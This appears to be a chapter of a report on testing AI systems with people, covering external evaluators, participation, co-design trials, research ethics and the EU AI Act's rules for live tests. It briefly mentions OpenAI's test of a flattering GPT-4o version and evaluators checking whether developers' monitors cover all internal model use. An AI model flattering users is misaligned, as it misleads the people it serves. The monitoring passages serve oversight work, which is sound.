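The arithmetic also holds only if the testers are a random sample of the eventual users, which they rarely are. The patients studied by Basu and colleagues averaged about four emergency department visits a year, compared with about one for adults on Medicaid nationally. Only 4% were Hispanic, compared with 29% nationally. Collecting more messages from the same network would have narrowed the confidence intervals without making the patients more typical.

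Volunteers need spare time and some interest in the subject, and people who have just lost their income may have neither. Members of paid online panels are easy to recruit in large numbers, but they are used to websites and written instructions. Because they want to be paid, they may also finish a task that an ordinary user would abandon. Panels are therefore a sensible way to find confusing wording, but they are poorly suited to estimating how many benefit applicants would give up halfway through a form.

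Enthusiasts often push a system hard and find faults that others would miss. But they also know how to phrase a request and when to try again, so a pilot made up only of enthusiasts may overestimate how well beginners would do. Some enthusiasts don't want to work without the tool, like the software developers who refused to join METR's second experiment, and a trial that loses them may underestimate the tool's benefit.

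One remedy is to recruit people where they will use the system. A benefits office could invite every tenth applicant over a month, pay them for their time and offer an interpreter. It should record who declined, and compare those who took part with all applicants by age, language and experience with computers. The comparison shows which groups are missing, though it won't remove the bias.

### Who has a reason to find faults?

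Developers know the most about a system and want to find faults that would embarrass them after release, but they have less reason to look for faults that would delay the release. Buyers want to find faults before they pay, but may prefer to overlook them once they have defended the purchase in public. Amsterdam was both developer and buyer. According to an article on the Pulitzer Center website, the manager of the pilot believed that promising early results had proved the team's approach right. The city still stopped the project after the pilot, so a stake in the result doesn't always prevent an honest decision.

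Outsiders have their own interests. A newsroom, for example, gains more from exposing a biased algorithm than from clearing a fair one. Lighthouse Reports dealt with this by publishing its code and data so that others could check its analysis. But privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it had to trust those numbers, and that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

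Kim and colleagues propose a more regular arrangement, *third-party assurance*, in which outside specialists examine both how an organisation built a system and how well it works. They interview everyone from leaders to affected people, collect data and documents, and grade each stage of the work on a four-level scale. The researchers tried the method on the document-tagging and housing tools, but did not interview affected people or collect data on how well the tools worked. The company had already withdrawn the tagging tool, so the trial could not test whether the interviews predict failures, though it shows they can explain one. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsored the centre that funded the research.

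*Independent verification organisations* would do similar work under an official licence. These proposals are quickly becoming law. Kalkar and colleagues list a California act of September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official recognition but doesn't require any company to use them. An Illinois law requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to have outside audits every year from 2028. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months.

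Who pays evaluators matters as much as whether they hold a licence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to another agency if they didn't like the rating. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. The evaluator would earn no more for a favourable report or for finding more faults. The design is good in principle, but many of the institutions it needs don't exist yet, and the proposal comes from people at organisations that work on AI evaluation.

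Kalkar and colleagues also object that most of these laws and bills focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. An audit for catastrophic risks would not reveal whether a benefits office was investigating the wrong people. They argue that each finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, so a new version or a new group of users would require another assessment.

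### Outside testing of frontier models

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a frontier model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks from models that a company uses only internally, and weaknesses in how it monitors them. Apollo evaluates AI models and hopes to work inside the companies that develop them, so it would benefit if they adopted embedded testing. The argument still holds, because someone who sees only the finished model can't know what earlier versions did.

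In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR has begun to receive this access and will publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but considers the four organisations credible.

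Evaluators can find weaknesses even with less access. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The finding means that readers should not have relied on the company's argument alone, though it doesn't mean that the risk was high.

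Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. For example, if a developer says it monitors all internal use of a model, an evaluator could look for use that the monitors don't cover. Apollo warns that the work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the developer ignores their findings.

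### Cost, secrecy and expertise

One objection to outside testing is that companies won't pay for it. A lawyer at a large car manufacturer told Kim and colleagues that no organisation the lawyer had worked with would volunteer, since internal teams know the system and the business better. Limiting outside testing to high-stakes uses would reduce the cost. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent check. Testing early also saves money, since a few conversations with staff could have spared the company its unwanted tagging tool. These measures make the cost reasonable, but a company probably won't invite criticism unless a law or a customer requires it.

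Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for frontier models. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read such material in a secure setting and publish only their conclusions, much as Amsterdam released totals instead of personal records. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding documents.

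The objection about expertise applies to both lay participants and professionals. A housing worker told Kim and colleagues that their questions were so far from the worker's usual way of thinking that the answers might not have helped, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. But many of the questions were about how the team had developed the system. People can describe what happened to them without knowing how a model works, and the PeopleLens replay tool let parents and teachers judge the system's behaviour without reading code.

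Jauhar and colleagues suggest involving non-experts mainly at the beginning and end of a project, and leaving most of the technical work in between to specialists. They would also involve non-experts in choosing the variables, because many biases enter at that step. Amsterdam's council, for example, objected to the use of year of birth as a variable.

Professional evaluators are scarce, and many share social circles and opinions with the staff of the companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues recommend certifying evaluators and barring them from assessing any company in which they or a close relative own shares. They also recommend barring evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. Certification will take years to set up. Until then, a city that wants an outside check on a benefits tool could hire a statistician and an experienced benefits adviser to examine the same sample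 of flagged applications.

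## How much say should participants have?

A project can invite the right people and still ignore their advice. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to abandon Smart Check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that one reason was the low rate of fraud, about 3% of applications. The council had no power to stop or delay the test, and the city went ahead. Nearly 1,600 applications had passed through the model by the time the official in charge stopped the pilot in November 2023.

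### From being watched to being in charge

People can take part in a test with very different amounts of influence. The differences are easiest to see when someone objects. In the outpatient clinics with the warning tool, four degrees of say might look like this:

| Degree of say | Example | If participants object |
|---|---|---|
| Being observed | Researchers record which warnings clinicians dismiss | Nothing happens unless the researchers notice |
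| Being consulted | Patients answer a survey about the tool | The clinics can ignore them |
| Helping to set the measures | Patients help to choose which harms the trial counts | The results have to address their concern |
| Being able to change or stop the project | A patient panel can suspend the trial | The clinics have to act |

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked public involvement in planning on eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to educate or "cure" the public. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because people can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. In placation, they formally advise while officials keep the right to decide, as in Amsterdam. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs. In partnership they negotiate with officials, under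 delegated power they hold most of the votes, and under citizen control they run the programme.

People can be useful in testing without having any power. Developers learn a great deal from watching someone struggle with a screen, and even Amsterdam's overruled council got the city to drop the applicant's age from the model. Arnstein called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". That description is too harsh for testing, although being useful to a project doesn't in itself give participants a say in it.

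Participants can also have more say in some parts of a project than in others, which a ladder doesn't show if each project is placed on a single rung. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) ask four questions about a project: why people take part, what is open to discussion, who is involved, and what form their participation takes. For each question they distinguish four modes. A project can *consult* people about their preferences, *include* them in discussing options that others have defined, *collaborate* with them on creating the options, or let them *own* both the process and the decision. The clinics could let patients decide which harms matter and only consult them about the colour of the warnings. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that ownership is the right goal for every project.

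The power to stop a trial doesn't fit neatly into either scheme, because it protects patients more than any survey does but doesn't let them propose a better tool. Patients who want a different tool need to be involved before the developer has decided what to build.

### Late involvement and small decisions

Most projects involve people too late for them to influence the system's purpose. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that described their approach to AI design as participatory. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, but only 8 let them influence the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 let them influence technical choices such as the type of model, the data it used or the score at which it would flag a case. Most projects consulted people once, and only 3 involved members of the community from beginning to end.

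None of the projects let participants decide against using AI. This partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers, since a community that rejected a system at the outset would rarely appear in a paper about designing one. The selection explains much less of the other results, because a project that went ahead could still have let people influence its purpose, and nine in ten did not.

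Few commercial developers appear to involve people in order to give them more power over decisions. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with a survey of 130 people who develop AI and interviews with ten of them. Guidance from 26 of the organisations recommended involving people in order to shift decision-making power towards those a system affects. Only 11% of the developers gave this as a reason for involving anyone, while 58% mentioned understanding people's needs and 48% mentioned making the product easier to use.

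The methods matched these aims. Developers mostly asked outsiders to test prototypes (42%) or usability (41%), usually after the system's purpose and main features were fixed. None of the ten interviewees said that users or affected people had helped set a system's objective. Prototype tests are worth doing, but a benefit applicant who is asked whether a form is clear has no chance to say that the city should not score applications.

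People with no commercial tie to the product rarely took part. While 32% of the developers said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved any of those people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. Kallina and colleagues found that developers who expected their system to affect a group were no more likely to involve that group. However, only about 14 developers had involved non-users and about five had involved the public, so the survey could easily have missed a difference.

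Developers may avoid wider involvement because they don't want to hear what participants might say. Eight of the ten interviewees said what people told them could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management was concerned only about bad publicity. The interviewees had volunteered for a study about involvement, so they probably cared about it more than most developers do. The survey relied mainly on Prolific, which could not select AI developers directly, and the participants were mostly men in the UK. Its percentages are therefore rough, but involvement may typically be even more limited than they suggest.

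Hospital staff also have limited influence over the tools they will use. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies published since 2012. Staff mostly helped to specify requirements, fit the tool to their work and improve how it explained its output. In six studies they helped to choose the model's variables, but developers generally decided how the model worked. The review deliberately included studies that only consulted staff, and many papers described the process too briefly to show who made the decisions.

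Doctors took part in nearly all the studies, nurses less often and therapists only occasionally. This imbalance can affect the model as well as the staff. Nurses watch patients throughout the day and may notice a subtle change in behaviour that is never entered in the structured part of the record. If only doctors choose the data, the model may miss a warning sign that a nurse would have found obvious.

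### A chatbot designed with patients

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese project that gave patients more influence. Its chatbot, P&P Care, asks people about their health, suggests possible diagnoses and recommends tests. The researchers built it through *co-design*, in which future users or affected people help decide how a system works and how to test it.

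The 36 community co-designers were 12 patients, 8 carers and 16 health workers, all from Beijing. They began in September 2024 by trying three existing health chatbots. Community members also acted as researchers and designers, while the researchers used the chatbots as if they were patients who read poorly. Li and colleagues hoped this role swap would prevent token involvement and keep the researchers from dominating.

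The co-designers clearly influenced the result. Older people said they didn't know how to start a conversation with a chatbot, so the team made a short video about it. This became part of a set of lessons, each no more than 30 seconds long, which also covered how to end a consultation and control its length. Community members also helped to set the measures of success. They told the researchers that they would most value concise exchanges with a health chatbot and consultations of the length they expected, and both became scores in the later trial. The project therefore reached the third degree in the table above. Li and colleagues aimed for "parity in influence", but they describe no right for the community members to stop the project.

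Two pilots then revealed problems that the workshops had not solved. In the first, in Beijing, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing, so the team added speech recognition. The second involved 50 patients in ten other provinces. In the mountainous areas of Sichuan and Chongqing, the network was so poor that only four of the ten patients completed their consultation. With so few patients, the true completion rate could have been anywhere from about 12% to 74%, but even 74% would have been a serious problem.

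The engineers made the chatbot shorten its replies on slow connections, store some content on the phone, wait longer for a response and prioritize text. In a simulation of a very bad network, 98% of consultations then reached the end. The later trial provides better evidence because it used real connections in all 11 provinces. Only 31 of 2,202 people dropped out because of network trouble, and the rate was similar in rural (1.7%) and urban areas (1.0%). Li and colleagues don't report a separate rate for the mountains.

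The workshops gave people much more influence than the pilots did, but the most serious fault appeared when ten patients tried to use the chatbot where they lived. Co-design in one city cannot replace a pilot in the places where people will use the system.

### What the trial tested

The trial took place in March 2025, and its analysis covered 2,113 people. Participants were randomly assigned to use P&P Care either after seeing the lessons or without seeing them. Assessors who didn't know which people had seen the lessons then read the conversations and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without them.

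The trial is good evidence that the lessons changed the conversations, but weaker evidence that people understood their health better. Those who saw the lessons had conversations about 22% longer, so the assessors had more chances to find signs of understanding. Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between the two groups. The assessors came from the panel that had helped to develop the chatbot. Even the higher of the two groups' average scores was below the target of 3.5 that the team had set during development. Tests with simulated patients had suggested a gain of 1.25 points, about twice the 0.61 that the trial found with people.

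Both groups used the same co-designed chatbot, so the trial can't show that co-design made it better. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the approach proved "essential" for bringing such models to places with few resources. The trial supports the narrower claim that the co-designed lessons improved the assessors' scores, though a team might have made equally good lessons without involving patients.

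The trial also had no usual-care group, because doctors were scarce and many did not want researchers to record their visits. Li and colleagues instead compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recorded visits and 110 online consultations, and the chatbot scored higher. But patients were not randomly assigned to the different kinds of care, and a transcript is a poor record of a visit in which the doctor examines the patient, as happened in 39% of the recorded visits. Even if the chatbot had scored higher in a fair comparison, that would not have shown that co-design was the reason.

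### How to test co-design itself

A trial of co-design would have to randomise how systems are developed. Suppose 20 teams start with the same model. Ten work with a patient panel that can vote on the design, and the other ten spend the same money and time on ordinary development, including usability tests. Patients then use the finished chatbots without knowing how the teams developed them, and independent doctors judge whether the patients chose the right care.

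Each team's patients form a cluster, so the number of teams matters more than the number of patients. With only one team of each kind, a difference between the chatbots might just mean that one team had better engineers. With 20 teams, 100 patients per chatbot and an ICC of 0.05, the 2,000 patients would provide as much information as about 340 independent patients.

A third group of teams could have panels that only give advice. Comparing them with the voting panels would show whether voting power improves the product or developers only need the information participants provide. *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research*, which found no study that had tested the effect of participants' involvement, recommends controlled trials with different levels of participation. A single project could run a smaller test by keeping the version from before the co-designers' changes and randomly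 assigning users to the old or new version. This would show whether the changes helped, but not whether an ordinary team would have thought of them.

No trial appears to have randomised co-design for an AI system. The closest example comes from mental health services in Australia. Palmer, Chondros and colleagues (2021), in *The CORE study*, randomly decided when nine teams would begin a co-design programme. Service users, carers and staff had six hours of training and planned improvements to the service in three two-hour meetings. The 287 service users rated their own recovery on a scale from 24 to 120. After adjustment, the average was 1.7 points lower once co-design had begun, with a confidence interval from 3.8 points lower to 0.4 higher.

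This result makes a worthwhile improvement in recovery unlikely, since the researchers had designed the study to detect an effect equivalent to about 5 points. It doesn't show where the programme fell short. The participants may have planned the wrong improvements, or the services may not have carried them out.

Other health research is more encouraging. *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* reviewed 23 randomised trials, all with a moderate or high risk of bias. Four large trials found that having people help develop and deliver care for pregnant women reduced deaths among newborns, but not among mothers. Because people helped with both, the reduction can't be credited to their role in development alone. Other trials found that involving patients made written information easier to understand.

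Comparisons without randomisation add little evidence. *Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement, Nutrition, and Sleep* found some evidence of success for 16 of 24 programmes (67%) that had involved users in development and 10 of 14 (71%) that had not. With so few programmes, the true difference could be 25 percentage points or more in either direction. Co-design can improve some products and services, but there is no good evidence yet that it generally makes AI systems work better.

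### Arguments for a strong say

The argument from fairness is that people who bear the risks of a test should help decide whether those risks are worth taking, even if their involvement doesn't improve the results. Amsterdam hoped that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year, while an applicant it wrongly flagged could face a delayed payment or an unannounced home visit. An individual right to refuse, where one exists, protects the person who uses it but doesn't change the project for anyone else.

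Stopping a project can also harm people. When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A panel with the power to stop a test should therefore see evidence about the existing method as well as the new one. The risk that stopping a test will cause harm is a weak reason to deny the panel that power.

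Local knowledge is another reason to involve people, but developers can often get it through a survey or a pilot, as P&P Care's engineers did in the mountains. Giving participants power becomes important when the organisation doesn't welcome what they know. Nearly half of the people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said the main difficulty was getting their organisation to act on what they had learned. A company will readily fix a confusing button after a consultation, but it may not give up a profitable feature unless participants have a binding vote.

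People may also accept a decision more readily if they took part in it. But a panel of 15 is unelected, and its members may disagree with most of the people they represent. In Amsterdam, elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it began. They had a better claim than the Participation Council to decide whether the city should use such a model, but the Participation Council had the better claim on which errors would hurt applicants most.

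### Arguments against it

Some critics worry more that participants will have only the appearance of power than that they will have too much. *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as token participation if people have no enforceable right to influence the result. One developer told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that token involvement can be worse than none if it reinforces existing inequalities or replaces real influence.

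Two hours may be plenty for finding a confusing instruction, but it doesn't justify claiming that the community approved the system. Developers can make the difference clear by announcing beforehand which decisions are open and publishing afterwards what they did about each recommendation, and why. Amsterdam's case would still be hard to classify. openresearch.amsterdam describes the Participation Council's role as crucial, and the city eventually stopped because it could not rule out discrimination, which had been one of the council's concerns. But the pilot's poor results might have led the city to the same decision without the council's advice.

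Participation is also work, and it is often unpaid. Only five of the 37 studies in the review by Rambach and colleagues reported paying clinical staff or giving them protected time, though others may have done so without mentioning it. If staff have to attend after a shift, the panel will consist of those with the most control over their schedules, who are more likely to be doctors than nurses. Paying participants solves much of this problem, and the test's budget should include it.

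A panel may not represent the people it speaks for. In 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the project's leaders chose the participants, and P&P Care's co-designers all came from one city. An unrepresentative panel can still find faults, because one person who can't open the app is enough to reveal a problem, but it has a weaker claim to make choices for other people. The more power a panel has, the more important it is to select its members openly or at random instead of from the developer's contacts.

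Delay matters if a useful tool reaches patients later, but co-design need not take years. Li and colleagues went from the first workshop to the trial in about six months. Some teams try to save time by training a model on participants' preferences and using its predictions as their votes. In one project that Delgado and colleagues studied, people's priorities changed while they were giving the training examples. They might begin by wanting resources close to home, for instance, and later decide that poverty mattered more. A model trained on their early answers would have kept voting based on priorities they no longer held.

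Groups will also disagree. Several of the clinical studies reported tensions between professions, and one team held separate sessions for doctors and nurses so that rank would have less influence on what people said. The manager of Amsterdam's pilot doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. A group that is left out will still have its objection, but may not raise it until the system is in use and changes are more expensive. A project needs a rule for settling disagreements, agreed before anyone knows whom it will favour.

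The outpatient clinics could divide the decisions by subject. Patients would choose which harms the trial counts and how large an increase in each they would tolerate. Clinicians would decide when a warning appears during a visit, and a statistician would calculate how many patients the trial needs. A paid panel made up mostly of patients could suspend the trial if a harm exceeded the agreed limit. The clinics' managers could restart it only after answering the panel's concerns in writing and getting approval from someone who works for neither the clinics nor the developer.

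## What protection are people in a test owed?

A patient panel that can suspend the clinics' trial protects patients as a group, but each patient also has rights that no panel can waive for them. Most of these rights come from the ethics of medical research. A US government commission set them out in the 1979 Belmont Report, after journalists exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease.

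### What participants can claim

*Informed consent* means that people agree to take part after learning what the test involves, and that they can refuse without losing anything. In the outpatient clinics, this applies to clinicians as well as patients. A clinician may find it hard to refuse an employer, so someone other than their manager should ask for consent.

Participants can also withdraw, which may mean the clinics switch the tool off for their visits, stop collecting their data or delete the data they already have. But if the patients who leave are the ones the tool has harmed, deleting their records makes the tool look safer than it is. The clinics should therefore explain before the trial which records they would delete.

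*Fair sharing of risk* requires that the people who bear the risks of a test also stand to benefit. A company that tried a tool on poor patients because they were easy to recruit, then sold it only to private hospitals, would fail this requirement. Penda's trial in Kenya did better, because the clinics that tested the tool would also use it.

Participants should also keep access to whatever proves useful. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in 2024, requires researchers and sponsors to plan before a trial begins for continued access for participants who still need a treatment that the trial finds beneficial and reasonably safe. Providing access is cheaper for software than for most drugs, but a developer can withdraw a model at any time, so the clinics should put continued access in the contract.

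### When to stop

Researchers should decide before a trial what would make them stop it. Suppose treatment normally fails in 2% of the clinics' patients, and the researchers check the results after the tool has been used for the first 200 patients. They would expect four failures.

| Failures that trigger a pause | Chance of pausing if the tool is harmless | If it doubles failures | If it triples failures |
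|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 2% | 41% | 85% |
| 7 or more | 11% | 69% | 96% |

The lower threshold is probably better. A pause for review delays the test by a few days, but without one, a tool that doubles treatment failures would keep harming patients until the next check. For the same reason, a single death that a wrong warning may have caused should trigger a review, regardless of the statistics.

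Stopping a test early because the tool seems to work requires stronger evidence than a single check at the end would. If researchers check five times and stop at the first result that is significant at the usual 5% level, a useless tool has about a 14% chance of appearing to work. One common correction lowers that level to about 1.6% for each of the five checks. An independent committee should review the results for each group and advise on stopping, so that the researchers don't have to see them.

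### When individuals can't opt out

In some cluster trials, people can't refuse the intervention being tested. If a clinic is randomly assigned to use a new system for deciding who sees a doctor first, the system applies to every patient there. The clinic's manager can let researchers in but can't consent for the patients. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 set of ethical guidelines for cluster trials, allows an ethics committee to waive consent if the study would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk.

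Researchers should check whether opting out is impossible or just inconvenient. The clinics could easily switch off the warning tool for one visit. If 10% of patients in the tool group opted out but stayed in the analysis, the measured benefit would shrink by about a tenth, and the trial would need about 23% more patients to detect it. It is reasonable to enroll that many more so that patients have a choice about their own care. Where patients can't opt out, the clinics should still put up notices, let patients keep their records out of the study and tell them the results.

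### Experiments on users

Technology companies often test changes on users who have agreed only to general terms of service. In January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of emotional posts that some users saw, in an experiment on 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, a difference of about 0.1%. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After public protest, the journal that published the experiment expressed concern that the study's methods might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

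Defenders of such experiments point out that Facebook could have made the same change for everyone without asking users or measuring the effects. Michelle Meyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. Requiring consent only for experiments could therefore encourage companies to release changes untested.

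This is a good argument against asking for consent every time a button changes colour. It doesn't justify trying to alter people's moods, because the comparison assumes that imposing the change on everyone would have been acceptable. Consent through general terms is enough when the possible harm is trivial and users would expect the change. For a chatbot that gives medical advice or comforts distressed people, a company should ask for consent separately, exclude children and have someone outside the product team review the plan. OpenAI's test of the flattering version of GPT-4o shows that a change in tone can also require these protections.

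### Watching a prediction come true

Silent trials create a different problem, because researchers may see a warning that nobody acts on. In 2015, officials at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development proposed to score newborns for their risk of abuse or neglect, then wait to see whether the predictions were right. The minister, Anne Tolley, wrote on the proposal that the children were "not lab rats" and stopped the study.

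The case for the study was that nobody would have lost any help, since families would still have received the usual services and social workers would still have responded to reports of abuse. Acting on the scores could also have done harm. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the original model, reported in 2013 that 48% of the children in the highest-risk tenth had a confirmed finding of maltreatment by the age of five. An investigation could have frightened or stigmatised the families of the other 52%. Even the 48% figure depends on what child protection staff had found, and they may look harder at families they already know. Much of the harm from mistakes would have fallen on Māori families, who are overrepresented in the child protection system.

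The case against the study was that a roughly even chance of abuse is too high to ignore. That chance easily justifies offering a nurse's visit that the parents can decline, though not removing a child. The babies could not consent, and their parents' interests might have conflicted with theirs. The ministry would also have had a list of the children at risk, which a study without the model would not have produced.

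Tolley was right to reject this design, but the ministry still needed to test the model. It could have scored children born in 2010 using only the records available at their birth, then compared the scores with what had happened to them by 2015, so no official would have had to stand by. Running the model silently for a few weeks would have shown whether it worked with live data, without waiting for any child to come to harm. If the model passed and there were too few nurses to visit every high-risk family, the ministry could have offered the visits by lottery and measured whether they helped.

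Hospitals can't always avoid the dilemma this way, but before a silent trial begins they can agree on when to reveal a hidden warning. If a warning concerns serious harm that staff could still prevent, a doctor outside the research team would check it and alert the patient's team if it seemed right. The researchers would report how often this happened and analyse the results with and without those patients. The rule should depend on how reliable the model has proved, since doctors in Toronto would have learned nothing from the warnings of a kidney model that flagged every scan.

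### What consent forms leave out

*Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined the consent forms of 114 trials that involved AI. The trials came from a June 2025 search of ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry.

| What the form told participants | Forms |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the type or use of AI | 66 (58%) |
| Nothing about risks | 21 (18%) |
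| No emergency contact | 15 (13%) |
| That they could withdraw | 114 (100%) |
| Nothing about what happens to their data if they withdraw | 51 (45%) |
| That researchers would destroy the data | 30 (26%) |
| That researchers would keep using data already collected | 29 (25%) |
| That they could choose | 4 (4%) |

The 58% is the most striking figure, but it is hard to interpret because it combines the type of AI with its use. Patients need to know whether a program will influence their diagnosis, but not that it is a "convolutional neural network". Researchers often had the information, since only 30% of the registry entries failed to describe the AI method. Leaving out the risks is a clearer failure, even though Su and colleagues rated only three of the 114 trials as high-risk. Every study that uses personal records has at least a privacy risk, which was the most common risk in the forms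 that did mention risks.

Many participants would also have struggled to understand what the forms did tell them. Only 16 forms were both short enough to read in about ten minutes and written below college level, and the forms for riskier trials were no easier to read. Su and colleagues propose 15 minimum requirements for consent forms, which would fill the gaps but could also make the forms longer. A first page explaining what the AI does, who can overrule it, what could go wrong, and how to leave the trial would help participants more than extra paragraphs at the end.

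The sample may not be typical, because Su and colleagues could study only forms that researchers had made public. The versions patients signed may have been different, and a form doesn't record what a doctor or nurse explained in person.

### Europe's conditions for a live test

The EU AI Act gives some of these ethical claims legal force. It sets rules for testing high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, policing and deciding who gets welfare benefits. These rules cover tests outside a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which an authority supervises a system's development and testing. In July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 (available on EUR-Lex) extended them to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Recital 141 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, explains that safeguards such as consent are required because of the possible consequences for individuals.

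The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets 11 conditions, which a developer must meet before and during a test.

The developer first writes a *testing plan* and submits it to the national regulator. The plan covers the test's purpose, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The Commission, the EU's executive, must specify the details in a separate regulation, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The rules it adopted on November 10 concern sandboxes, and Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026) describes them. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists the rules for testing plans as a separate item. Until the Commission adopts the rules for testing plans, national regulators could ask for quite different plans.

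The regulator must then approve the test. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer can treat the plan as approved, unless national law doesn't allow tacit approval. This prevents a regulator from blocking a harmless test because it is slow, but it also lets a dangerous test through if the regulator is short of staff. Tacit approval would be easier to defend if it applied only to low-risk tests.

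Most developers also register the test in an EU database. Annex IX of the EU AI Act requires them to give contact details, a description of the system, a summary of the plan and notice of any suspension. Tests for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. Under Article 71, other entries are also open only to regulators and the Commission unless the developer agrees to publish them. Participants receive the test's registration number but may be unable to use it to look up the test.

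The *time limit* is six months, which the developer can extend by another six after notifying the regulator and explaining why. That is plenty of time for a trial like Penda's, with two weeks of follow-up, but far too short to check a prediction about a child's first five years.

Participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability must be "appropriately protected", a phrase the article doesn't define. The condition also leaves out people who are vulnerable because they depend on the organisation running the test. Someone applying for welfare may be afraid to refuse a request from the office that decides the claim.

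It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs. A score is easy to reverse, but some actions taken because of it are not. If Amsterdam tested Smart Check under these rules, it could remove a wrong flag but could not undo an unannounced home visit. A city that took this condition seriously would have a person check each flag before any home visit.

The remaining conditions require:

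- a legal presence in the EU
- safeguards for data sent abroad
- a written agreement with any organisation that helps to run the test
- qualified people to oversee it
- informed consent

The developer is liable for damage under ordinary liability law. After a serious incident, it must report to the regulator and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "serious" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. A near miss like those in California's construction zones would probably not count.

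### Consent and supervision

The EU AI Act's *Article 61* lists what participants must be told before they agree: the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, their right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for an output to be reversed or ignored. They also receive a dated copy of their consent. The list includes "possible inconvenience" but not the risk of harm, which is strange because the law calls the systems being tested high-risk. Participants who leave can demand that the developer delete their personal data immediately and permanently.

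The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. An arrest is a negative effect, so a European police force could not use this exception for trials like London's.

The Act has no exception to its consent rules for cluster trials, although EU law on medicines allows a simpler form of consent in some low-risk ones. A health service that wants to randomise whole clinics would have to ask every participant for consent, even if the risk was minimal. The Act also defines a "subject" only as a person who participates in the test, so it is unclear whether the term covers a patient whose records a silent model processes.

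Under Article 76 of the EU AI Act, the regulator can suspend, end or order changes to a test in its country after a serious incident, or if it believes the developer has broken the conditions for testing. Anyone can report an incident to the regulator. Article 60 also requires countries to let regulators inspect tests without warning, which matters because participants may not notice a breach.

Inside a sandbox, the regulator can waive the time limit and the protection for vulnerable people. Waiving the time limit makes sense if the regulator is watching the test closely, but that seems a much weaker reason to waive appropriate protection for a child.

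### Cars and other machines

The EU AI Act's Article 60a, added in July 2026, lets each country permit live tests of AI in cars, aircraft, trains, machinery and similar products. The country must first adopt its own rules and notify the Commission. According to a Council of the EU document, one reason for wider testing is that it would benefit industries such as carmaking.

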